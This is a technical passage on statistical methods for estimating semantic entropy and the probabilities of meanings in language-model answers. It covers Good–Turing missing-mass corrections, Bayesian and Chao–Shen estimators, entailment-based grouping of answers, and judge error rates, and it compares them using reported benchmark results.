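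Unlike an entropy, the default result can be negative. If all ten answers are "Paris" and each has a likelihood of 0.9, the group's total is 9 and the result is $-\ln 9$, or about −2.2. Such scores may still rank confident answers below uncertain ones, but they can't be used to find the probability of a meaning. A study that reports "semantic entropy" without its settings could have used any of these versions.

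Another library weights answers by likelihood as an alternative to counting. CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)* says this provides "finer-grained uncertainty estimation", and that groups with high-probability responses have larger weights. The scores are finer, because counting ten answers can produce only a few different scores. But counting already gives probable responses more weight, because they appear more often.

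### What likelihoods can add

Likelihoods are useful as a lower bound. If the grouping is correct, the likelihoods of the distinct strings in a group add up to no more than the meaning's probability, as with a list of paraphrases. In the typical sample, A has a probability of at least 0.5 and B of at least 0.05, so A's probability lies between 0.5 and 0.95. Normalizing discards these bounds. It raises A's estimate from 0.5 to 0.91 by assuming that the unseen 0.45 divides between the meanings in the same proportion as the part already seen.

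For short answers the bound can be nearly exact. In the earlier example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", about 65% of samples of ten answers contain all three strings, and their likelihoods give the exact probabilities of both meanings. Even without "London", one copy of each of the other two answers is enough to show that the model names Paris with probability at least 0.9. The estimate from counting has a standard deviation of 0.09.

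Likelihoods can also give an unbiased estimate. Survey statisticians use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each distinct item's value by its chance of being in the sample. Here each distinct string contributes

$$\frac{p(s\mid x)}{1-(1-p(s\mid x))^n}$$

With ten answers, A's string contributes 0.5005 and each of B's strings contributes 0.105. A sample contains 4.78 of B's strings on average, so B's estimate averages the correct 0.5. The estimate for A is also much more stable than the count, because A's string is missing from only one in a thousand samples. If a string is so rare that $np$ is far below 1, it contributes almost exactly $1/n$, the same as in a simple count. So when every wording is rare, as in most long answers, using the likelihoods gives almost the same estimate as counting.

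### Combining counts with lower bounds

Ciosek and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in a Bayesian estimator. It starts from a belief about the probabilities of the meanings and updates this belief with the sample:

1. Assume for now that the question has $K$ possible meanings. The initial belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible way of dividing a total of one among $K$ meanings.
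2. Add the counts. If the sample contains $c_j$ answers with meaning $j$, the belief becomes a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha+c_1,\dots,\alpha+c_K$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the initial belief.
3. Rule out every division that gives some meaning less than the total likelihood of its distinct strings in the sample.
4. Average the entropy over the divisions that remain, using numerical integration.
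5. Repeat this for different values of $K$ and average the results, weighted by how common each value is in a separate set of training questions.

The estimator uses the likelihoods only in step 3, as lower bounds, so it doesn't weight them twice. Suppose $K=2$ and $\alpha=1$, and that two of ten answers have meaning A and eight have meaning B. If A's true probability is 0.5, a sample with two or fewer A's occurs about 5% of the time. The estimate from the count is 0.2, but the likelihood of a single string with meaning A shows that A's probability is at least 0.5. After step 3, the average probability of A is 0.56.

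The correction can also make a good estimate worse. With five answers for each meaning, the count is exactly right, but step 3 rules out every value below 0.5 and raises the average to 0.61. That is still much better than the 0.91 from normalized likelihoods, and the error shrinks as the counts grow.

The variance of the belief measures how uncertain the entropy still is. The adaptive version of the algorithm keeps drawing answers until this variance is low enough, so harder questions get more answers.

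Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimators with three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B) on four sets of questions. They generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions per set, used 200 of those questions to learn how many meanings to expect, and tested on the other 800. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the twelve combinations of model and question set.

| Estimator | Two answers per question | Five answers per question |
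|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Count | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Normalized likelihoods | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Normalized likelihoods, with length normalization | 0.685 | 0.765 |

With two answers, likelihoods help a little, since counting shows only whether the two agree. With five, plain likelihoods do worse than counting in ten of the twelve combinations, and length-normalized likelihoods do about as well as counting. The Bayesian estimator has the highest average in both columns, but its advantage over counting shrinks from 0.072 with two answers to 0.016 with five. Five is a realistic number because Farquhar and colleagues suggest in a guide to their method that about five answers may be enough.

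With one answer per question, counts and normalized likelihoods always give an entropy of zero, so their AUROC is 0.5. The Bayesian estimator still scores between 0.62 and 0.84, because a single answer with a likelihood near one shows that the entropy must be low.

Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needs only 53% of the samples used by Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC (59% in an earlier version of the paper). Part of the saving should come from drawing more samples for harder questions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, also use an adaptive Bayesian estimator, and add importance sampling to find answers with different meanings. They report needing about 50% fewer samples than existing methods when the budget is small. Neither team reports how close the estimated probability of each meaning is to the true probability.

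## Meanings that do not appear in the sample

A meaning that none of the sampled answers expresses gets probability zero, whether the estimate counts the answers in each group or adds up their likelihoods. A sample of ten answers misses a meaning 35% of the time if its probability is 0.1, 60% if it is 0.05 and 90% if it is 0.01.

A handful of moderately rare meanings is enough to make gaps normal. In an example from McCabe and colleagues, the second most likely meaning has half the probability of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on. If there are five such meanings, ten answers miss one of them on average. For $K$ equally likely meanings, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the average number that appear in $n$ answers:

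$$K\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n\right]$$

With twenty meanings, ten answers contain about eight.

The plain entropy estimate, which puts each group's share of the answers into the entropy formula, is therefore too low on average. Twenty equally likely meanings have an entropy of 3.00, but the estimate from ten answers cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

The estimate is too low on average even with only two meanings. The model that names Paris with probability 0.9 and London with 0.1 has a true entropy of 0.33. A sample of ten with no "London" gives an estimate of zero, which is 0.33 too low, while a sample with two gives 0.50, only 0.18 too high. The average over all samples of ten is 0.27. The same happens with any distribution because entropy is a concave function, so chance errors that make the shares too uneven lower the estimate by more than errors that make them too even raise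 it. Likelihood weights don't remove the problem, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes both versions of semantic entropy as too low.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all meanings absent from the sample, which is also the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. The standard estimate is $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

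Suppose ten answers have five different meanings among them, which appear 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three meanings appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10.

We can learn about the meanings that didn't appear in the sample from those that did. To see why, we can hide one of the ten answers and check whether its meaning occurs among the other nine. The hidden answer's meaning is new exactly when it appears only once in the full sample. Repeating this for every answer gives three with new meanings out of ten.

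The algebra is short. A meaning $c$ with probability $p_c$ appears exactly once in $n$ answers with probability $np_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all meanings and dividing by $n$ gives the average value of the estimate:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the probability that $c$ is missing from $n-1$ answers and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the average missing mass after $n-1$ answers. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, uses the same identity to predict how often a language model will encounter a continuation that was not in its training data.

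The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes a sample with one answer fewer. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) puts the average excess at no more than $1/n$. In the example with five meanings of decreasing probability, the average estimate from ten answers is 0.14, compared with an average missing mass of 0.12.

A single estimate can be much further off. Ten answers can only give multiples of 0.1, and the known guarantees say nothing about such small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one under which, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no larger than

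$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence and $n=10$, this limit on the error is 1.70, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The limit falls below 1 at 28 answers and reaches 0.1 at about 2,600. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case limit, but an estimate of 0.3 from ten answers is still only a rough indication.

The estimate is also sensitive to grouping mistakes, because one wrongly separated answer creates a meaning that appears once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that unmerged paraphrases inflate the missing mass for this reason. If two of the three single answers in the example were rewordings of the most common meaning, the counts would be 7, 2 and 1, and the estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.1.

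### Covered probability and the number of meanings

If the missing mass is 0.3, the sample covers 0.7 of the probability. McCabe and colleagues use this to estimate how many meanings the model could express in total, by dividing the number observed, $k$, by the coverage:

$$\hat K=\frac{k}{1-f_1/n}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

For the counts 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 this gives 50/7, or about 7.1 meanings, of which the sample contains five.

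McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of meanings that appear in the sample, but the formula uses the Good–Turing estimate of the share of probability that those meanings carry. The two shares are sure to agree only when all meanings are equally likely. Suppose a model expresses one meaning with probability 0.9 and a hundred others with probability 0.001 each. A typical sample of ten answers has nine with the common meaning and one with a rare meaning. The estimated missing mass is 0.1, close to the true value of 0.099. But the estimated number of meanings is 2/0.9, or about 2.2, when the true number is 101, because the sample covers about 90% of the probability but only 2% of the meanings. Unseen meanings tend to be rarer than those already seen, so the estimated number will usually be too low.

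### Correcting the entropy

The ecologists' standard correction, by Chao and Shen, uses the missing mass in two steps:

1. Multiply every observed share by the estimated coverage, which leaves room for the unseen meanings.
2. Apply the Horvitz–Thompson division to each meaning's term in the entropy formula, so that rare meanings that did appear also stand in for similar ones that didn't.

With $\hat p_i$ for the share after step 1, the estimate is

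$$\hat H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat p_i\ln\hat p_i}{1-(1-\hat p_i)^n}$$

In the example, step 1 turns the shares 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.35, 0.14 and 0.07. A meaning with probability 0.07 has a 52% chance of appearing at least once in ten answers, so step 2 nearly doubles its term. The entropy estimate rises from 1.36 to 1.81.

McCabe and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR conference in 2026, wanted to fix two weak points. If no meaning appears exactly once, the Good–Turing formula returns the number of meanings already seen, and if every answer has a different meaning, it divides by zero. Their hybrid estimator adds evidence from a graph whose nodes are the answers. The strength of each link is the probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over the two directions. They then compute

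$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_i)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how strongly the nodes connect. A tight group of answers with no links to the rest adds 1 to this sum, and partly linked groups add fractions. The hybrid takes the larger of this figure and the Good–Turing number, or the graph's figure alone if every answer has a different meaning. It then uses $k/\hat K$ as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

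The graph contains only sampled answers, so with ten answers its estimate of the number of meanings cannot exceed ten. When all ten answers differ, which is the strongest possible sign that many meanings are missing, the hybrid still estimates at most ten.

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. For Gemma-2 9B, the table shows the mean squared error of entropy estimates from ten answers, with semantic entropy from 100 answers as the reference value.

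| Questions | Plain | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (facts from short passages) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| POTATO (many right answers) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every set of questions, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, the root mean squared error fell from 1.28 to 0.88. For comparison, ten equally likely meanings have an entropy of 2.30.

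The correction can also make the estimate too high. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 12B gave only two meanings in 100 answers, and both happened to appear among the first ten. The hybrid estimate was about ten times the reference. Similarly, if a model gives two meanings with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the true entropy is 0.06. The rarer meaning appears in about one in ten samples of ten answers. When it appears once, the plain estimate is 0.33, and Chao–Shen raises it to 0.53.

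### The 100-answer reference

Nobody knows the true entropy for these questions, so the errors in the table are only distances from a reference estimate. That reference is a plain estimate from 100 answers, and it must be too low wherever those answers miss meanings. One POTATO question, for example, asks for a piece of music by Beethoven and has hundreds of right answers.

McCabe and colleagues defend the reference by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each further batch of ten adds little information. This is weaker evidence than it seems. For a model with 1,000 equally likely meanings, going from 90 to 100 answers would raise the plain estimate by only about 0.1 but leave it 2.4 below the true value.

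The reference also weights groups by likelihood, but the weighting probably caused little distortion because, on average, the weighted probabilities were nearly identical to the shares from counting. The same classifier grouped the answers for both the estimates and the reference, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the classifier's mistakes.

If the reference is too low, the plain estimate is even worse than the table shows, and the hybrid's upward correction is more justified. We can therefore safely conclude that plain entropy from ten answers is too low, though the exact errors are unreliable.

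### Newer estimators

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a softer version of the hybrid. It estimates the missing mass from meanings that appear twice as well as those that appear once, which gives 0.26 instead of 0.3 in the example. Its graph-based estimate of the number of meanings is $\sum_i e^{-\beta\lambda_i}$, where $\beta$ is a tuned constant, so every eigenvalue contributes. When the estimated coverage is high, the method averages this estimate with the one from the counts, giving most of the weight to the counts. When coverage is low, it uses a smooth approximation of the larger estimate. A final step adds $(k-1)/2n$, a term that statisticians normally use to correct an estimate of entropy, not of the number of meanings.

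The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated number of meanings, measured against the number found in 100 answers, across four models and five sets of questions.

| Estimator | 5 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings observed | 4.18 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| Good–Turing | 3.66 | 3.30 | 1.43 |
| Hybrid | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.38 |
| Soft hybrid | 2.86 | 3.01 | 1.14 |

The gain over the earlier hybrid is clear with five answers but almost zero with ten. Better counts also did not reliably help detect wrong answers. With five answers, the soft hybrid had an average AUROC of 0.694 and plain entropy had 0.671, but with ten, plain entropy scored higher, at 0.705 to 0.694. These differences are hard to interpret because the same results include "discrete semantic entropy", which is plain entropy by the paper's definition, at 0.639 with five answers and 0.649 with ten.

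McCabe and Huang's SENECA, from May 2026, replaces the Good–Turing estimate with a missing mass that is consistent with itself:

1. Estimate the number $u$ of unseen meanings, using an existing method for estimating the total.
2. Assume some missing mass $m$. Multiply the observed shares by $1-m$, and divide $m$ equally among the unseen meanings.
3. Work out the average missing mass that $n$ answers from this distribution would leave.
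4. Adjust $m$ until the result of step 3 equals $m$.

With $\hat p_i$ now standing for the observed shares, the condition is

$$m=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-m)\hat p_i\left[1-(1-m)\hat p_i\right]^n+m\left(1-\frac{m}{u}\right)^n$$

For the counts 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the solution is about 0.20 if there are two unseen meanings and about 0.30 if there are five. The answer therefore depends on a guess about the number of unseen meanings, which the sample doesn't show. However, the method avoids the extreme estimates of Good–Turing. For example, when two meanings appear five times each, it gives a missing mass of about 0.01, while Good–Turing gives zero.

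McCabe and Huang tested SENECA mainly on samples simulated from 72 distributions whose entropy they knew, which is more convincing than a comparison with 100 answers. With ten draws and 20 to 50 equally likely categories, the average root mean squared error was 1.39 for the plain estimate, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. When a few categories were much more common than the rest, SENECA's advantage over Chao–Shen nearly disappeared (0.56 against 0.57 in the most uneven case). SENECA also ranked first at estimating the diversity of 58 real collections of tropical insects from samples of each.

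Across five language models and six sets of questions, SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected entropies all predicted wrong answers better than plain entropy. The choice of correction made practically no difference, as their overall AUROCs were within 0.0006 of each other.

The estimator in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) models only the list of counts, ignoring which meaning has which count. It treats each meaning's probability $r$ as a draw from an unknown distribution $\pi$, and the meaning's count as a Poisson variable with mean $nr$. It then finds the $\pi$ that makes the observed counts most likely. This is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The fitted $\pi$ gives estimates of the entropy and of other quantities, such as the number of new meanings that a larger sample would reveal. Given 60 of Shakespeare's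 sonnets, the method predicted the number of new words in the rest more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

Ma and Yang also tried it on four language models and three sets of questions, with 200 questions per combination and ten answers per question. It had a higher AUROC than both plain entropy and a likelihood-weighted version in nine of the twelve combinations, but it beat plain entropy by only 0.004 on average. They counted a question as a hallucination when 50 further answers differed too much from a reference answer by the same model. The test therefore measures how well ten answers predict the variability of fifty, and doesn't check whether any answer is true.

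### Feared answers and unseen probability

Someone worried about a particular harmful answer needs the probability of that answer, but the missing mass is the total probability of all unseen meanings. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the many published results about the missing mass apply only to this total. A missing mass of 0.1 may belong to one unseen meaning with probability 0.1 or to a hundred with probability 0.001 each. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) likewise notes that the standard tools cannot distinguish many extremely rare categories from a single fairly common one. These tools also cannot show whether any of the unseen meanings is harmful.

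A missing-mass estimate of zero does not show that the sample contains every meaning the model could produce. If ten answers have two meanings, which appear six and four times, no meaning appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. But a meaning with a probability of one in a million would be absent from 99.999% of such samples, so its absence is almost no evidence against it. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a meaning's absence from ten answers only shows, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below 0.26.

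Pawar and colleagues found that for many wrongly answered questions, all the sampled answers fell in one group. With a single group, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, so there is nothing to correct, and SENECA also reduces to the plain estimate. When they tried the hybrid correction on GPT-5.4, the AUROC stayed the same on four of seven sets of questions and changed by at most 0.025 on the others.

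A guaranteed upper limit on the missing mass also limits the probability of any feared answer that is absent from the sample, because no unseen meaning can be more probable than all unseen meanings together. This includes dangers that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops such a limit for failures of AI agents. A tester runs sessions one at a time, and can check the limit after each one and stop when it is low enough.

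The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least $u$. The tester starts with a capital of 1, and after each session multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(u-Z)$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the session revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Once it does reach 20, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence. With $u=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and no new failures, this takes 32 sessions. Since early sessions usually reveal many new failures, which would ruin the tester, the full method averages over bets of different sizes and different starting times.

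Li, Hays and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 0.1. A version that used an AI judge and verified only some of its labels reduced the number of verified labels to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions. They also prove that no valid method is guaranteed to stop soon after the true chance falls below the target, because the chance may be only just below the target. For a target of one in a million, even a run with no new kinds of failure would have to last about three million sessions.

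## Deciding which answers count as the same meaning

Every estimate of a meaning's probability depends on a rule for which answers count as the same, and changing the rule can change the estimate more than sampling more answers would. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One of three sampled answers gave 1998, and the other two gave 1 October 1998. The grouping algorithm put the year and the full date in different groups, so semantic entropy indicated a likely confabulation, although the answers do not conflict.

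The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so a test that requires entailment in both directions treats them as different meanings. Counting the answers then gives the year alone a probability of 1/3 and the full date 2/3. If we instead want the probability that the model says the launch was in 1998, all three answers count and the estimate is 1. Farquhar and colleagues comment that the exact day probably doesn't matter for this question but would for others. So no rule is right for every purpose, and a probability is meaningful only if we know which distinctions the rule ignores.

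### Groups that depend on the order of the answers

Mutual entailment is transitive in logic, but a classifier's judgments of it may not be, because the classifier accepts any pair that is close enough and several small differences can add up to a large one. The grouping algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, so two answers in the same group can differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their test sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, though they found no noticeable problem when they inspected the groups.

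Suppose we ask a model why a shop closed, and ten answers include "It ran out of money" (A) four times, "It couldn't pay its debts" (B) twice and "It went bankrupt" (C) four times. Suppose also that the classifier accepts A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. The groups then depend on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Groups | Estimated probability of A's group | Entropy |
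|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B; C | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| B | A, B and C | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | A; B and C | 0.4 | 0.67 |

A larger sample doesn't help, because the first answer still determines the groups.

For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that matches two answers if one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. Even with a perfect classifier, this rule can put contradictory answers in the same group. For example, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "15 November 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers end up in one group.

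Comparing every pair of answers makes their order irrelevant. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, links every pair that passes the entailment test and treats each connected set of answers as one group. *HEDGE* (2025) also merges all linked answers. In the shop example, both methods would always produce a single group.

But one wrong link can merge two large groups. Suppose five answers say "Paris" and five say "London", and the classifier wrongly links a Paris answer to a London answer 1% of the time, independently for each pair. There are 25 such pairs, so the chance of at least one wrong link is 22%, and one wrong link raises the estimated probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 1. The first-member method compares only five of these pairs, and each mistake moves only one answer.

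### Agreement with human grouping

McCabe and colleagues tested several grouping methods against a person's judgement. They used POTATO, their set of 131 questions with more than one right answer each, and sampled 100 answers per question from GPT-4o mini. A human annotator then sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers used three measures of agreement:

- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that the method and the annotator treat alike, either both putting them together or both keeping them apart.
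- The Fowlkes–Mallows index considers only pairs that were put together. It is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of the method's pairs that the annotator also put together, and the share of the annotator's pairs that the method also put together.
- Normalized mutual information measures how well an answer's group under one grouping predicts its group under the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

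Pairwise agreement, the Fowlkes–Mallows index and mutual information can score the same grouping differently. If a method puts five "Paris" answers and five "London" answers in one group, it gets 20 of the 45 pairs right, so its pairwise agreement is 0.44. Its Fowlkes–Mallows index is higher, at 0.67, because it put together every pair that belongs together. Its mutual information is 0, because knowing that an answer is in the group doesn't help you tell which city it names.

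The first three columns of figures cover questions where the annotator found several meanings among the answers, and the last column covers questions where the annotator found only one. The vector methods turn each answer into a vector of numbers and link answers whose vectors are within a set distance of each other.

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Pairwise agreement | Pairwise agreement, one meaning |
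|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Vectors, distance 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Vectors, distance 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Entailment did best on most measures, but vectors did nearly as well at the right distance. Tripling the distance merged many different meanings, which lowered the mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27.

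The last column gives a rough idea of the error in a group's probability, though these scores don't measure it directly. If 100 answers all mean the same thing and a method splits them into groups of 90 and 10, pairwise agreement is 0.82. We would therefore expect an average of about 0.80 if the method typically lost a tenth of a meaning's probability. The same average could also come from many perfect groupings and a few very bad ones. The test used a single annotator, so it can't show how often two people would disagree.

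Entailment models also merge answers that differ in meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which compares answers across prompts and models, reports that 8% of 200 pairs merged by an entailment model were clearly wrong. On two sets of short factual questions, using entailment instead of exact matching lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. When answers are short and have few paraphrases, wrong merges may do more harm than missed ones.

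### Factual equivalence

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that researchers have spent too much effort on formulas for combining comparisons between answers and too little on the comparison itself. They tested the usual comparison methods and their own replacement on pairs of answers whose relationship they knew. A good method should give high scores to factually equivalent pairs and low scores to the rest.

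| Pair | Usual method | Its average score | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest right answers | Entailment classifier | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Right answer in a sentence and bare reference answer | Entailment classifier | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | General sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | Language model's internal state | 0.87 | 0.35 |

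The 0.29 comes partly from the rule of mutual entailment, not just from classifier error. In one example from Hoche and colleagues, the short answer names Charles Darwin as the author of a book and the long one adds that he published it in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so a classifier that rejects the pair is applying the rule correctly. They want a different rule, under which two answers are equivalent if they answer the question the same way, whatever else they say.

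Their replacement is an encoder that reads the question together with one answer and produces a vector of length 1. The similarity of two answers is the dot product of their vectors. To train it, they sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of two right answers, with vectors $u$ and $v$, and a wrong answer to the same question, with vector $w$. Training minimizes

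$$\max(0,\;u\cdot w-u\cdot v+0.2)$$

which is zero once the two right answers are more similar than the right and wrong ones by at least 0.2.

This assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. The assumption holds for the capital of France but not for a request to name a piece by Beethoven, where two right answers can name different pieces. The encoder also gets no training on whether two wrong answers mean the same thing. Hoche and colleagues show that it gives two wordings of the wrong answer "Madrid" a similarity of 0.98, but this is a single example and doesn't test whether the encoder separates wrong answers with different meanings.

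The encoder raised the AUROC in 120 of 126 cases, which covered seven uncertainty scores on 18 combinations of model and dataset, with 20 answers per question. The average AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The best score with the new encoder averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. Comparing the answers to one question took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second, because the encoder processes each answer once rather than every pair of answers.

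The encoder still requires a threshold to form groups, and Hoche and colleagues merged answers with a similarity above 0.5. For entropy computed from counts, the average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.656 with a threshold of 0.3, 0.724 with 0.5 and 0.751 with 0.7. But a threshold of 0.7 would separate a typical correct answer phrased as a sentence from the bare reference answer, since their average similarity is only 0.57. The threshold that best predicts errors may therefore split answers that mean the same thing.

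### Similarity as a matter of degree

Another option is not to draw a line at all. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy treats "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house". Their method uses degrees of similarity instead:

1. Run an entailment classifier on every pair of answers, and turn its predictions into link strengths.
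2. Compute a similarity matrix from the network of links, so that answers with strong links, direct or indirect, are similar.
3. Scale the matrix so that its diagonal sums to one.
4. Compute the entropy of its eigenvalues, which are never negative and sum to one.

The last quantity is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems. Suppose a model answers "apple" half the time and "granny smith" half the time, and the similarity between them is $k$. The matrix is

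$$\begin{pmatrix}1/2 & k/2\\ k/2 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$. If $k=0$, both are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as for two separate meanings. If $k=1$, the entropy is zero, as for a single meaning. If $k=0.8$, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33.

If all similarities are 0 or 1 and form consistent groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers, and the method gives ordinary semantic entropy. Allowing similarities between 0 and 1 seems to help predict errors. In Hoche and colleagues' comparison, the two original versions of this method had average AUROCs of about 0.68, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy.

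However, the method no longer gives the probability of any meaning. The eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1 equal the probabilities of Paris and London in the earlier example, but here the model gives each answer half the time. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to an equal mixture of the two answers and the smaller one to the difference between them.

We can still define a graded probability for a chosen reference answer $s_0$, by weighting every string by its similarity to $s_0$:

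$$\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,k(s,s_0)$$

This sum is easy to estimate by averaging the similarities between the sampled answers and $s_0$. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the sum is the ordinary probability of a semantic event. Otherwise, the sums for different meanings may not form a distribution. For example, if "apple" and "granny smith" each have probability 0.5 and $k=0.8$ between them, each gets 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, for a total of 1.8. Each sum is still a probability if the similarities are probabilities, but only then. If $k$ is the share of readers who would accept $s$ as meaning $s_0$, the sum is the chance that a random reader accepts a random output, whereas a dot product of 0.8 has no such interpretation.

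Spectral clustering keeps the groups separate, so each meaning still has an ordinary probability, but it allows for errors in the comparisons. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, assumes that a language model links two texts with probability $a$ if they mean the same thing and with a lower probability $b$ if they don't. The method compares all pairs and uses the eigenvectors of the resulting network's Laplacian matrix to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. A few wrong links don't necessarily merge two groups, whereas they would if every connected set of texts counted as one group.

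Liu proves that the method's entropy estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the number of texts, $n$, grows. The error from grouping shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the error from sampling, because $n$ texts provide $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. The proof assumes that the number of groups is known, although other methods can estimate it.

It also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random and independent. If the classifier always separates "1998" from "1 October 1998", more answers only increase the method's confidence in that division. Liu acknowledges that the method does not handle partial agreement.

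Liu tested it on 30 to 70 sentences that listed a man's hobbies in different orders, with two or three distinct sets of hobbies. The true entropies were between 0.69 and 1.09. GPT-3.5 linked 87% of matching pairs and 7% of non-matching pairs, and the average error in the entropy was at most 0.06. Ministral 3B linked 99% of matching pairs but also 77% of non-matching pairs, and the average error was 0.13 to 0.27. A Llama model linked only 17% of matching pairs, and the average error was 0.26 to 0.49. Errors were mostly small when $a-b$ was above 0.4.

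### When a judge answers yes or no

For a yes/no event, such as giving harmful help, a judge considers each output separately, so their order doesn't matter and no groups can merge by accident. But if the event is rare, even a very accurate judge can make the estimate far too high.

Let $P$ be the event's true probability, $r$ the judge's recall (the share of outputs in the event that it accepts) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of other outputs that it accepts). The rate that the judge reports is, on average,

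$$m=rP+f(1-P)$$

Suppose the true probability of the meaning is $P=10^{-5}$, and the judge catches every output that carries it but also wrongly accepts a fraction $f=10^{-3}$ of the outputs that don't. A million outputs then contain about 10 true cases and 1,000 false alarms, so the measured rate is about 0.00101, roughly a hundred times too high. Taking more samples only brings the estimate closer to 0.00101. The same judge would be accurate enough for a common event. If $P$ were 0.1, the measured rate would be 0.1009.

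Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula to estimate how many views on the image-sharing site Pinterest go to content that breaks the site's rules (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). They conclude that false positives matter more than missed cases when violations are rare, and choose their prompts accordingly. Missing a tenth of the cases lowers the estimate by a tenth, but false positives can multiply it by any factor.

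If $r$ and $f$ are known, solving the formula for $P$ removes the error on average:

$$P=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

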